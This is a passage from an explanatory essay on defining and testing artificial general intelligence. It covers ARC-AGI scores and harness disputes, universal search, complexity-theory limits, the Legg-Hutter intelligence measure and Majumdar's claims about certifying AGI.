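Memorising old puzzles helps little, because each puzzle has its own rule. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, the first version. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made test-takers combine several rules, and the average rose to about five minutes. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public.

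### One level of a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. In the basic set-up, the foundation tells a model only how to reply, that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

In one level of the game s5i5, the screen shows several coloured mechanisms with no explanation of what they do. The player discovers by clicking that one cell rotates something and that others lengthen or shorten particular mechanisms. The player still has to work out what the mechanisms are for and what counts as winning.

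ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes some of the notes that GPT-6 Astra made during this game. The model wrote down the coordinates of the controls, the lengths of the mechanisms, and a plan to extend the mechanism in colour 8 to length 3, retract the one in colour 10 to length 2, then shorten the first to 1. A level ends when the player reaches a winning position, and later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

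Earlier models often learned the controls without understanding the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the most common failure, in which a model correctly noticed that a key rotated an object but misunderstood how the game worked.

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system needs a, it earns (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

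Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps a game only if at least two of them finish every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people solved each game. A typical participant would presumably score well below 100%, because they would fail some games and take more actions than the median on about half the levels they finished.

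*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only moves in the game reduce the score, so a system can compute for as long as it likes between moves. In terms of Chollet's formula, the test penalizes experience gained during the game but not the use of computing power.

### How the three versions fell

The table combines figures from the ARC-AGI-3 paper and ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of model scores up to 20 November 2026.

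| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 98.5% (several models, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with more steps of reasoning | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play a game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |

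The contest winners ran on limited hardware and the commercial models did not, so the rows overstate the improvement in technique. The order of events on ARC-AGI-1 still suggests which methods helped. The winner in 2020 used brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely raised scores. Scores rose in 2024, when contestants began training their models further on each puzzle during the test, reaching 53.5%, and OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. The foundation concludes that the test detected when AI began adapting to new problems instead of retrieving familiar patterns.

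ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for a little over a year. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles in December 2025 by changing the prompt and code around GPT-5.2. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. Small offline systems also reached high scores. Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with one that scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

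On ARC-AGI-3, the best listed score rose to 7.8% and then 30.2% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. With the second harness, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) objects to treating human-like efficiency as the standard of good reasoning, because matching people's action counts doesn't show that a model learned the way they do. The objection is fair as a point about reasoning, but Chollet's criterion concerns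 how much experience a system needs, and the result is strong evidence about that.

Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra would have failed a criterion that limited the cost per game to what people earned.

### Which score describes the system?

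The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between requests. With the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. With the other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and software condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores at different reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
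|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI put 99.9% in the opening paragraphs of its launch announcement. The Next Web's headline summed up the complaint that followed: *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize now publishes both figures. It considers the standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models, since all of them get the same interface, and believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions.

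The higher figure seems more appropriate for a comparison with people. ARC Prize's human players kept their train of thought between moves, and a person who lost it after every move might also play badly. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the provider designed this feature for the model. The standard harness partly tests how well a model can write notes to rely on once its reasoning is discarded, which is a useful skill but not one the criterion mentions.

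When a harness is built specifically for the test, its designers may be supplying some of the intelligence. In the foundation's trials, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.33% without it. Part of the gain came from using a higher effort setting to rerun games that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and the foundation doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI.

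The harness also matters in the dispute over what held the earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes success on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning. People see a picture, while a model may receive thousands of numbers representing colours. If that were the main obstacle, low scores would be weak evidence about a model's ability to learn. The foundation takes the Duke result as evidence that the format isn't the limiting factor, since the same model could solve a game once it had the right strategy. However, a harness that lets a model process the grid with code may also help it perceive the grid.

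The gap between the harnesses persists in later models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%. If the pass mark were 75%, only Fable 5.2 of these three models would pass on the standard harness, but all three would pass with the adapter.

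### A rule that nobody can finish checking

Applied strictly, Chollet's practical rule can never confirm that AGI has arrived. However many tests AI has passed, somebody may still devise a new one that people find easy and AI fails, and one such test is enough to show that AI hasn't reached AGI.

New tests may also stop appearing because test makers lack the money to produce them, even if AI hasn't become any more general. To produce ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio and tried 414 candidate games on 486 people.

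A time limit and a budget would make the rule testable. Judges might declare that AGI had been achieved if ten independent teams, each with a year and $1 million, all failed to devise a test on which a random sample of adults beat the best AI system. These numbers are arbitrary, but people could agree on whether the condition had been met.

The judges would also have to decide what "easy for people" means. The foundation requires two people out of ten to finish a game. Requiring nine out of ten would leave fewer usable tests and make the definition of AGI easier to meet, with no change in the technology. The judges would also have to decide whether physical tasks count, since almost every adult can tie a shoelace and a system without hands cannot.

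Even among purely mental tasks, the rule can easily fail a machine that has general intelligence. A machine could learn nearly everything people can and still have a few weaknesses, such as misreading a certain kind of picture. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The rule is much less likely to pass a machine that lacks general intelligence, because the machine would have to pass every test that anyone managed to devise. In late 2026, test makers still had some success at stumping models with Humanity's First Exam, though not much with the best models.

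### Training towards each version

Chollet designed ARC to resist memorisation, but developers can train a model for a type of puzzle without seeing the actual questions. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes a method in which a model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that little in the real test is new to the model.

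The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether intentionally or not. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours as ARC does, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that training.

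For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 private, with mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. It also checked for pairs of games that were probably too similar, meaning that a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This check applies the idea behind D in Chollet's formula, where the length of a program measures how much is new.

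These precautions make the games less familiar, but the score still leaves out most of E. It includes the actions a system takes inside a game but excludes everything its developers did beforehand, including any training on thousands of imitation games. The foundation's official leaderboard is supposed to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation can't inspect a company's training data.

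Preparation improves scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system, built around a freely available model, that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on one graphics processor. The system did not train on the test games, but it had a purpose-built harness and, for part of the run, used a version of the model with additional training. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model, had scored 7.8% without such preparation a few months earlier, though on a different set of games.

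Training models towards a test can also make them better at other tasks. The reasoning methods that led to high scores on ARC-AGI-1 also made AI agents useful for programming. To distinguish real learning from preparation, testers can release a new kind of test and score existing models on it before developers can prepare them for it. Leading models tested this way on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 scored 0.5% or less, despite their high scores on the earlier versions.

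### After ARC-AGI-3

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra saturated it, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but wrote, "We are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, also wrote that evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model impressive but said that nobody yet knew how robust its ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

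After Astra's release, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and that he now expected AGI sooner, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He also reviewed the ARC Prize analysis before publication. His earlier forecast is consistent with that analysis because his definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and ARC-AGI-3 samples only a small part of that range.

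The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will address an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. This may be hard to reconcile with Chollet's practical rule. If the tasks call for ideas that few people would ever have, a system could fail them and still have roughly human ability. A test of everyday improvisation, such as using a coin as a screwdriver, could still be easy for ordinary people.

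## Solving any computable problem within given resources

The tests described so far depend on people choosing the tasks, and somebody can always object to the choice. One way to avoid choosing tasks is to call a system generally intelligent if it can solve any computable problem, given enough resources. A problem is computable if some program gives the right answer in every case and always finishes, however long it takes.

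### Why the problems have to be computable

People often describe AGI more loosely, as a system that can solve any problem. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that no system could do this, because some problems can't be solved by any program. The best-known example is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. The task is to determine, from a program's text and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

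Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a given program stops on a given input. H could then be used to build a program D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to predict whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if H predicts that p would stop, and stops if H predicts that p would run forever. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This makes H wrong about D, so no such program H can exist.

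A solver for the halting problem would be very powerful. For example, it could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these numbers one at a time and stop at the first that is not such a sum. The conjecture is true if the program never stops and false if it does, and the solver could tell which.

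The halting problem does not give people an advantage over machines, since people have no method that works for every program either. Many particular cases are easy to settle. Even the general problem becomes computable with a limit on the number of steps, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps.

### A short program that passes

If the criterion is restricted to computable problems, a program can meet it, but far too easily. Leonid Levin described such a program, now known as universal search, in 1973. It applies to any problem for which a program can check proposed answers, such as factoring a large number.

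Universal search tries all possible programs, starting with the shortest, and checks everything they output. It works in rounds, and in round i each program of l bits, where l is at most i, gets 2^(i−l) steps. A program therefore gets half as many steps for each additional bit of length and twice as many in each new round. With a suitable encoding of programs, round i takes at most 2^i steps in total, not counting the checks.

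A 3-bit program that would find the answer in 8 steps first gets 8 steps in round 6, because 2^(6−3) = 8. By the end of that round, universal search has used at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps, about 16 times as many as the program needed. In general, if a program of length l can find the answer, universal search takes longer than that program by a factor of at most a few times 2^l. This factor is constant in the sense that it depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem.

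The constant can be enormous. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, but its constant, 2^1000, is about 10^301. If that program took one second to run, universal search could take about 10^301 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even if a 50-bit program ran in a microsecond, universal search could take 36 years.

Some computable problems have no quick way to check an answer. In 2001, Marcus Hutter dealt with these by adding a search for proofs that a program is correct and runs within a certain time. On large enough inputs, his method is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that has such a proof. But it first has to find the proof, which could again take longer than the age of the universe.

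A programmer could write universal search in an afternoon, and hardly anyone would call the program intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that solving a problem over a very long time may take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work.

Defenders of the criterion could reply that universal search needs each problem stated as a program that checks solutions. If a client asks for a bridge that won't fall down, somebody has to write that program, and universal search can't do it. This is a real gap, but the criterion as worded doesn't cover it. Extending the criterion to "any computable problem, however people describe it" would make it much harder to meet, and most of the difficulty would then lie in understanding people.

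### Adding a resource limit

If a definition requires a system to solve every computable problem within a fixed time, no system can meet it, because some computable problems always take longer. A person can't multiply one million-digit number by another by hand in an hour, and a computer that can will fail on larger numbers.

Giving a system a relative time limit, such as ten times as long as the best possible program would need, doesn't work for individual questions, because for every question there is some program that just prints the answer. The judges would therefore also have to limit the length of the programs it is compared with, and the verdict would depend on where they set that limit.

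The criterion is therefore empty until someone specifies the resource budget. Majumdar similarly concludes that universal problem-solving is impossible if the range of problems is unrestricted, and that if someone restricts the range until success becomes possible, the success is due entirely to the restriction.

### Limits that intelligence can't remove

Some problems take a long time only because nobody has found a fast method, but the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that others have no fast method. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but no program can solve them in n² steps.

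The proof resembles the argument about the halting problem. A program D runs any program p on p's own text with a timer set to n³ steps, then outputs the opposite of p's answer. On long enough inputs, every program that takes n² steps finishes before the timer runs out, so D gives a different answer from each of them at least once, and therefore no n² program can do what D does.

A more natural example is determining whether a program stops within k steps. Adding a digit to k makes the step limit about ten times larger but lengthens the question by only one character. The theorem implies that no method can avoid this exponential growth in running time for all programs. Even a superintelligence would often have to run the program and wait.

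Most of the limits that matter in practice, however, were only ever conjectures, and several fell in October 2026.

| Limit | Meaning | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time hierarchy theorem | More time allows programs to solve more problems | Proved in 1965 |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n takes about n² steps | Refuted |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps | Refuted |
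| Exponential time hypothesis | 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n | Refuted |
| Satisfiability hypothesis | 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for every c below 1 | Open |
| P ≠ NP | Some answers are quick to check but not quick to find | Open |

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the first two conjectures in the table. They simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the change in the 3SUM exponent alone would save only about 1% of the steps.

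The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in which the solver must find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause gives three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination of values takes about 2^n attempts. According to the hypothesis, better methods could reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but not below some fixed fraction.

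OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another a day later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal research Claude model and includes a machine-checked proof in the Lean language. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

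where O hides a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but only just. Ignoring the constant and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent equals n when there are 65,536 variables. It falls to half of n only at 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) presents a calculation that one family of these methods can't beat the best earlier algorithm on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

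Brunner and colleagues recommend replacing the failed hypothesis with the satisfiability hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They show that many results based on the old hypothesis still hold under the new one, with slightly smaller exponents. They also give weaker assumptions to use if this one fails too.

The refutations leave open whether P equals NP. Roughly, P contains the problems that programs can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input length, and NP contains the problems whose proposed answers programs can check that fast. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes three barriers to a proof, discovered in 1975, 1994 and 2008, each of which rules out a broad family of known methods. The problem was still open on 23 November 2026, when Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026)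 reported alarm on social media that AI might soon solve it.

If P equals NP, then universal search, known since 1973, is already a polynomial-time algorithm for finding solutions to NP problems whenever solutions exist. Its running time would grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, though the constant factor could still make it too slow to use.

These results create a practical problem for any criterion based on what can be solved within a budget. Judges would need to know which problems are solvable in the time allowed, and often nobody knows. A judge in September 2026 would probably have excused a system for failing to find a faster-than-exponential method for 3-SAT, but would have counted the same failure against it a month later.

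### Averaging over every environment

Legg and Hutter use a weighted average of an agent's performance across problems, so the agent doesn't have to succeed on every one. Informally, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. The environment supplies an observation and a numerical reward, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats.

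In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The action is a guess of 0, 1 or 2, the observation is how the coins land, and the agent receives a reward for guessing correctly. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess 1. If the coins are biased, a good agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

The Legg-Hutter score of an agent is

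Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- **π** is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person at a keyboard.
- **μ** is an environment. A program must be able to calculate the probability of each possible observation and reward, although the outcomes themselves can be random.
- **V(μ,π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
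- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed reference machine, which amounts to choosing a programming language.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for all the environments.
- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score.

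The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a short program can print it by repeating one instruction. A random string of the same length almost certainly cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

The coin game fits the formula if a correct guess in round k earns 2^(−k), because the rewards then can't add up to more than 1. An agent that always guesses 1 is right half the time, so V = 1/2. Guessing at random gives V = 1/3, and always guessing 0 gives V = 1/4. The formula multiplies the agent's V by the game's weight and adds the result to what the agent earns elsewhere.

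The weights shrink exponentially as complexity increases. An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, while one of complexity 100 has a weight of about 8 × 10^(−31). The simpler environment therefore counts 2^90 (about 10^27) times as much. Raising V from 0.5 to 0.6 in the simpler environment adds far more to the score than going from complete failure to perfection in the more complex one.

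Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer because it follows from the simpler rule. Simpler environments have more weight in the score, so agents that make the same sort of guess score higher.

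### Why equal weights don't work

Environments can't all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights wouldn't add up to a finite total. Even for a finite set of tasks, equal weights can make the average useless. Suppose the tasks are all eight sequences of three binary digits, and an agent has to predict the third digit from the first two. After 00, the full sequence could be 000 or 001, and if both count equally, predicting 0 does as well as predicting 1. The same holds after 01, 10 and 11, so every method of prediction is right half the time.

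This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems. Every learning method has the same average performance when all possible patterns are given equal weight, because whatever it gains on some patterns it loses on others. Majumdar concludes that general learning always depends on an assumption about which tasks are likely. That is correct, but equal likelihood is also an assumption, and a very implausible one. If all patterns were equally likely, the sun having risen every day so far would be no evidence that it will rise tomorrow. The theorems show that somebody has to choose the weights, and the Legg-Hutter score uses one explicit choice of them.

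### AIXI and other agents

Hutter had already defined AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It keeps every environment consistent with what has happened so far and weights each by its simplicity. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and results, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can do this exactly, because none can calculate K.

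The agent with the highest average score can still do worse than a less intelligent agent in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a player gains $10 each time they answer yes. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player would keep answering yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer no and survive. Agents get a high average by making choices that would usually work, rather than by being lucky in one unusual environment.

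Some of the resulting rankings look sensible. Legg and Hutter show that a simple program with a table of which actions led to rewards would outscore Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue excels in one complex environment but can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. A program that remembers more of the past or plans one more step ahead will generally score higher than the simple one.

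*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the score as a theoretical basis for discussing AGI and superintelligence, though it says the score isn't meant literally. The report warns that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would be with a language model's design and training method, or between a trained model and AIXI after it had received the same training data. The score's resource budget has no fixed allowance for prior practice, and different allowances could change the ranking.

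The score also has no pass mark. "Roughly human" might mean the score of a median adult, but nobody knows what that score is. Genewein and colleagues think precise thresholds matter little for their purposes, as long as superintelligence scores much higher than AGI. That is enough for discussing how AI might develop, but a judge would have no threshold to compare a particular system's score with.

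### Calculating the score

As with Chollet's measure, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because of the halting problem. Proving that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest that produces some result requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these may still be running without having produced anything, and there is no general way to tell whether they ever will. Finding a short program gives an upper limit on K, but a shorter one might exist.

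The measure can still be estimated even though K is uncomputable. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness generated random programs in a tiny programming language, used them as environments, and averaged the rewards that several learning algorithms obtained. Short programs come up more often by chance, so this method approximates the intended weights without calculating K.

### Choosing the reference machine

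The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine alters K by at most a constant, because a program on the new machine can imitate the old one. They expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight in the score is 2^-K, so adding only ten bits to K divides the weight by 1,024.

Somebody could exploit this to make a foolish agent look brilliant. For an agent that always presses the left button, they could design a machine on which the one-bit program "0" describes an environment that gives a total reward of 1 if the agent always presses left and 0 if it ever presses right. Every other program would have to start with a hundred 1s. The machine could still run any program, so it would qualify as universal.

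On this machine, the left-pressing environment has weight 1/2, and all the others together have weight at most 2^(−100). The agent that always presses left scores at least 1/2, and no other agent can outscore it by more than 2^(−100). AIXI, built on the same machine, would also press left, because any other action would risk losing the reward.

Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They also proved that an AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score close to the minimum on another.

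There is no generally accepted definition of a "natural" machine that would rule out these machines, with their peculiar biases, as rigged. Ordinary programming languages can also differ by many bits in the length of the shortest program for a particular environment, so two systems with similar scores could swap ranks when the tester switches languages.

A better reply is to fix the machine in advance and publish it with the results. People could then agree on how to estimate the score. But they could no longer claim that nobody chose the task set, because the choice of machine determines how much weight each task gets. Leike and Hutter's result rules out the score as an absolute measure of intelligence, but a test on an agreed machine could still be useful.

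### Simple environments and slow agents

Even with a sensible machine, very simple environments dominate the score. If describing chess takes 500 bits more than describing a guessing game, chess gets 2^500 times less weight. A system might therefore get close to the maximum score with no ability at chess, conversation or anything else that people value.

Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, so their combined effect is larger than each one's small weight suggests. But the weights of all environments add up to no more than 1, so a finite list of environments supplies any chosen share of the total, such as 99.9%. A short program can also produce a very rich world, much as the few rules of chess allow an immense number of games, but someone has to show that the particular rich worlds people care about have short descriptions.

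An environment's complexity is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so a test there can't distinguish between agents. They still weight environments by complexity because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations of the world rather than for solving hard problems.

The formula also doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. An agent that takes a thousand years to choose each action can score as highly as one that takes a second, because V counts turns rather than time. Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI that does at least as well, in a certain provable sense, as any agent with a program of up to l bits that takes up to t steps per action. It needs about t × 2^l steps per action. With l = 1,000, the factor 2^l is as impossibly large as it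 is for universal search.

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe propose an "anytime" test meant to fix several of these problems. They measure the complexity of an environment by adding the logarithm of its running time to the length of its program, so a 50-bit program that runs for 2^30 steps has a complexity of 80. Unlike K, this measure is computable, because running time limits how many alternatives the tester has to consider.

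They also exclude environments in which the agent's actions stop having any effect, and balance rewards and penalties so that random actions earn zero on average. The test starts with simple environments and little time. When the agent does well, the environments become more complex and it gets more time in them. When it does badly, they become simpler. A tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test runs in real time, so a slow agent gets less done and scores lower.

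In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm. They reported in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* that the algorithm did about as well as the people. Q-learning could not hold a conversation or plan a trip, so a pass mark set at human level would have produced a false pass. The trial was small, and the simplification may have removed the parts that favoured people. Even so, the result is what one would expect if simple, abstract environments don't test most of what people can do.

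### Is generality relative?

Majumdar argues that no choice of tasks can give an absolute measure of general intelligence. In his framework, a system has it only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a resource budget. The system must also meet nine conditions, including succeeding on most tasks, learning new ones within the budget, benefiting from earlier practice, and accurately estimating its chance of success.

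These are close to the four slots of a testable definition, except that Majumdar leaves out the comparator. He considers "human-level" meaningless because people vary so much and there is no standard set of tasks for comparing them. A tester can remove that ambiguity by stating the comparator and the task set.

Majumdar argues that generality is relative by taking one task that a system does well and one that it does badly. The system succeeds if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does. This is correct but shows very little, since a student's exam mark would also change if the examiner counted only the questions the student got wrong. It doesn't follow that the same system would be judged general under one reasonable distribution, with thousands of varied tasks, but not under another.

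He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can turn a pass into a failure, but his proof requires the change to be larger than the failure rate that the criterion tolerates. Suppose a system has to succeed on 95% of tasks, and the only task it fails has no weight in the original distribution. The system would still pass unless the new distribution gave that task more than 5% of the weight. A system that already fails 4% of the time is more fragile, since giving a failed task an additional 1.1% of the weight would be enough. But any system close to a pass mark has this problem, whether or not the test is about general intelligence.

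Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. According to the theorem, a system can't be robust if some change to the tasks, such as rewording them, ever makes it do noticeably worse. The proof works only if the criterion for robustness allows no such cases. The system could easily qualify as robust under a criterion that allowed rewording to noticeably worsen performance on 2% of tasks.

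His point about the worst case is sounder. If a system must do well under every possible distribution over a finite set of tasks, it must do well on every task, because a distribution could consist entirely of its weakest task. This gives the same result as scoring a system by its weakest domain. A system could still succeed on a modest list of tasks, but the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that every system with a fixed time limit fails on some computable problem.

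### Can anyone certify AGI?

Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure can certify general intelligence. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to all non-trivial properties of what programs do. Suppose a certifier could read the text of any program and always correctly determine whether it is an AGI. Someone could then take an arbitrary program p and write a new program that runs p and, if p stops, behaves exactly like a known AGI. The new program is an AGI exactly when p stops, so the certifier would solve the halting problem, which no computable procedure can do.

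The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but people can still establish the truth about a particular system. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it adds numbers correctly, yet engineers regularly verify that particular adding circuits do. Testers can also observe a system's behaviour instead of deducing it from the code.

Rice's theorem also probably doesn't apply to Majumdar's own definition. The argument needs programs that might run forever before doing anything useful, but his definition gives every system limited resources. If the new program hasn't finished running p when the time runs out, it fails the task. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, a tester can run the system on all of them. Exact certification may still be impossible over infinitely many tasks, but showing this would need a different proof.

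Random sampling often provides enough evidence. If tasks come from a known distribution, testing a system on about 2,400 random tasks estimates its success rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. But with any fixed number of trials, some systems will be too close to the pass mark to judge reliably. For example, if a criterion allows a failure rate of up to 5% and a system's true rate is 6%, the system has a 29% chance of completing twenty random tasks without a failure. More trials reduce the uncertainty, and a judge can decide in advance how much to accept. Majumdar makes the stronger claim that no finite number of observations can settle the matter for all distributions, but his proof doesn't establish this as written.

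Majumdar also argues that an AI system could not reliably improve itself by certifying that its successors are AGIs, and that a forecast of when AGI will arrive has no formal meaning unless it specifies the task distribution and the method of evaluation. But a system could improve itself without this certification by testing its successors on samples of tasks, as human developers do. He is right that a forecast needs a stated distribution, but his theorems give no reason to think that a forecast with one can't come true.

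### Whose tasks should count?

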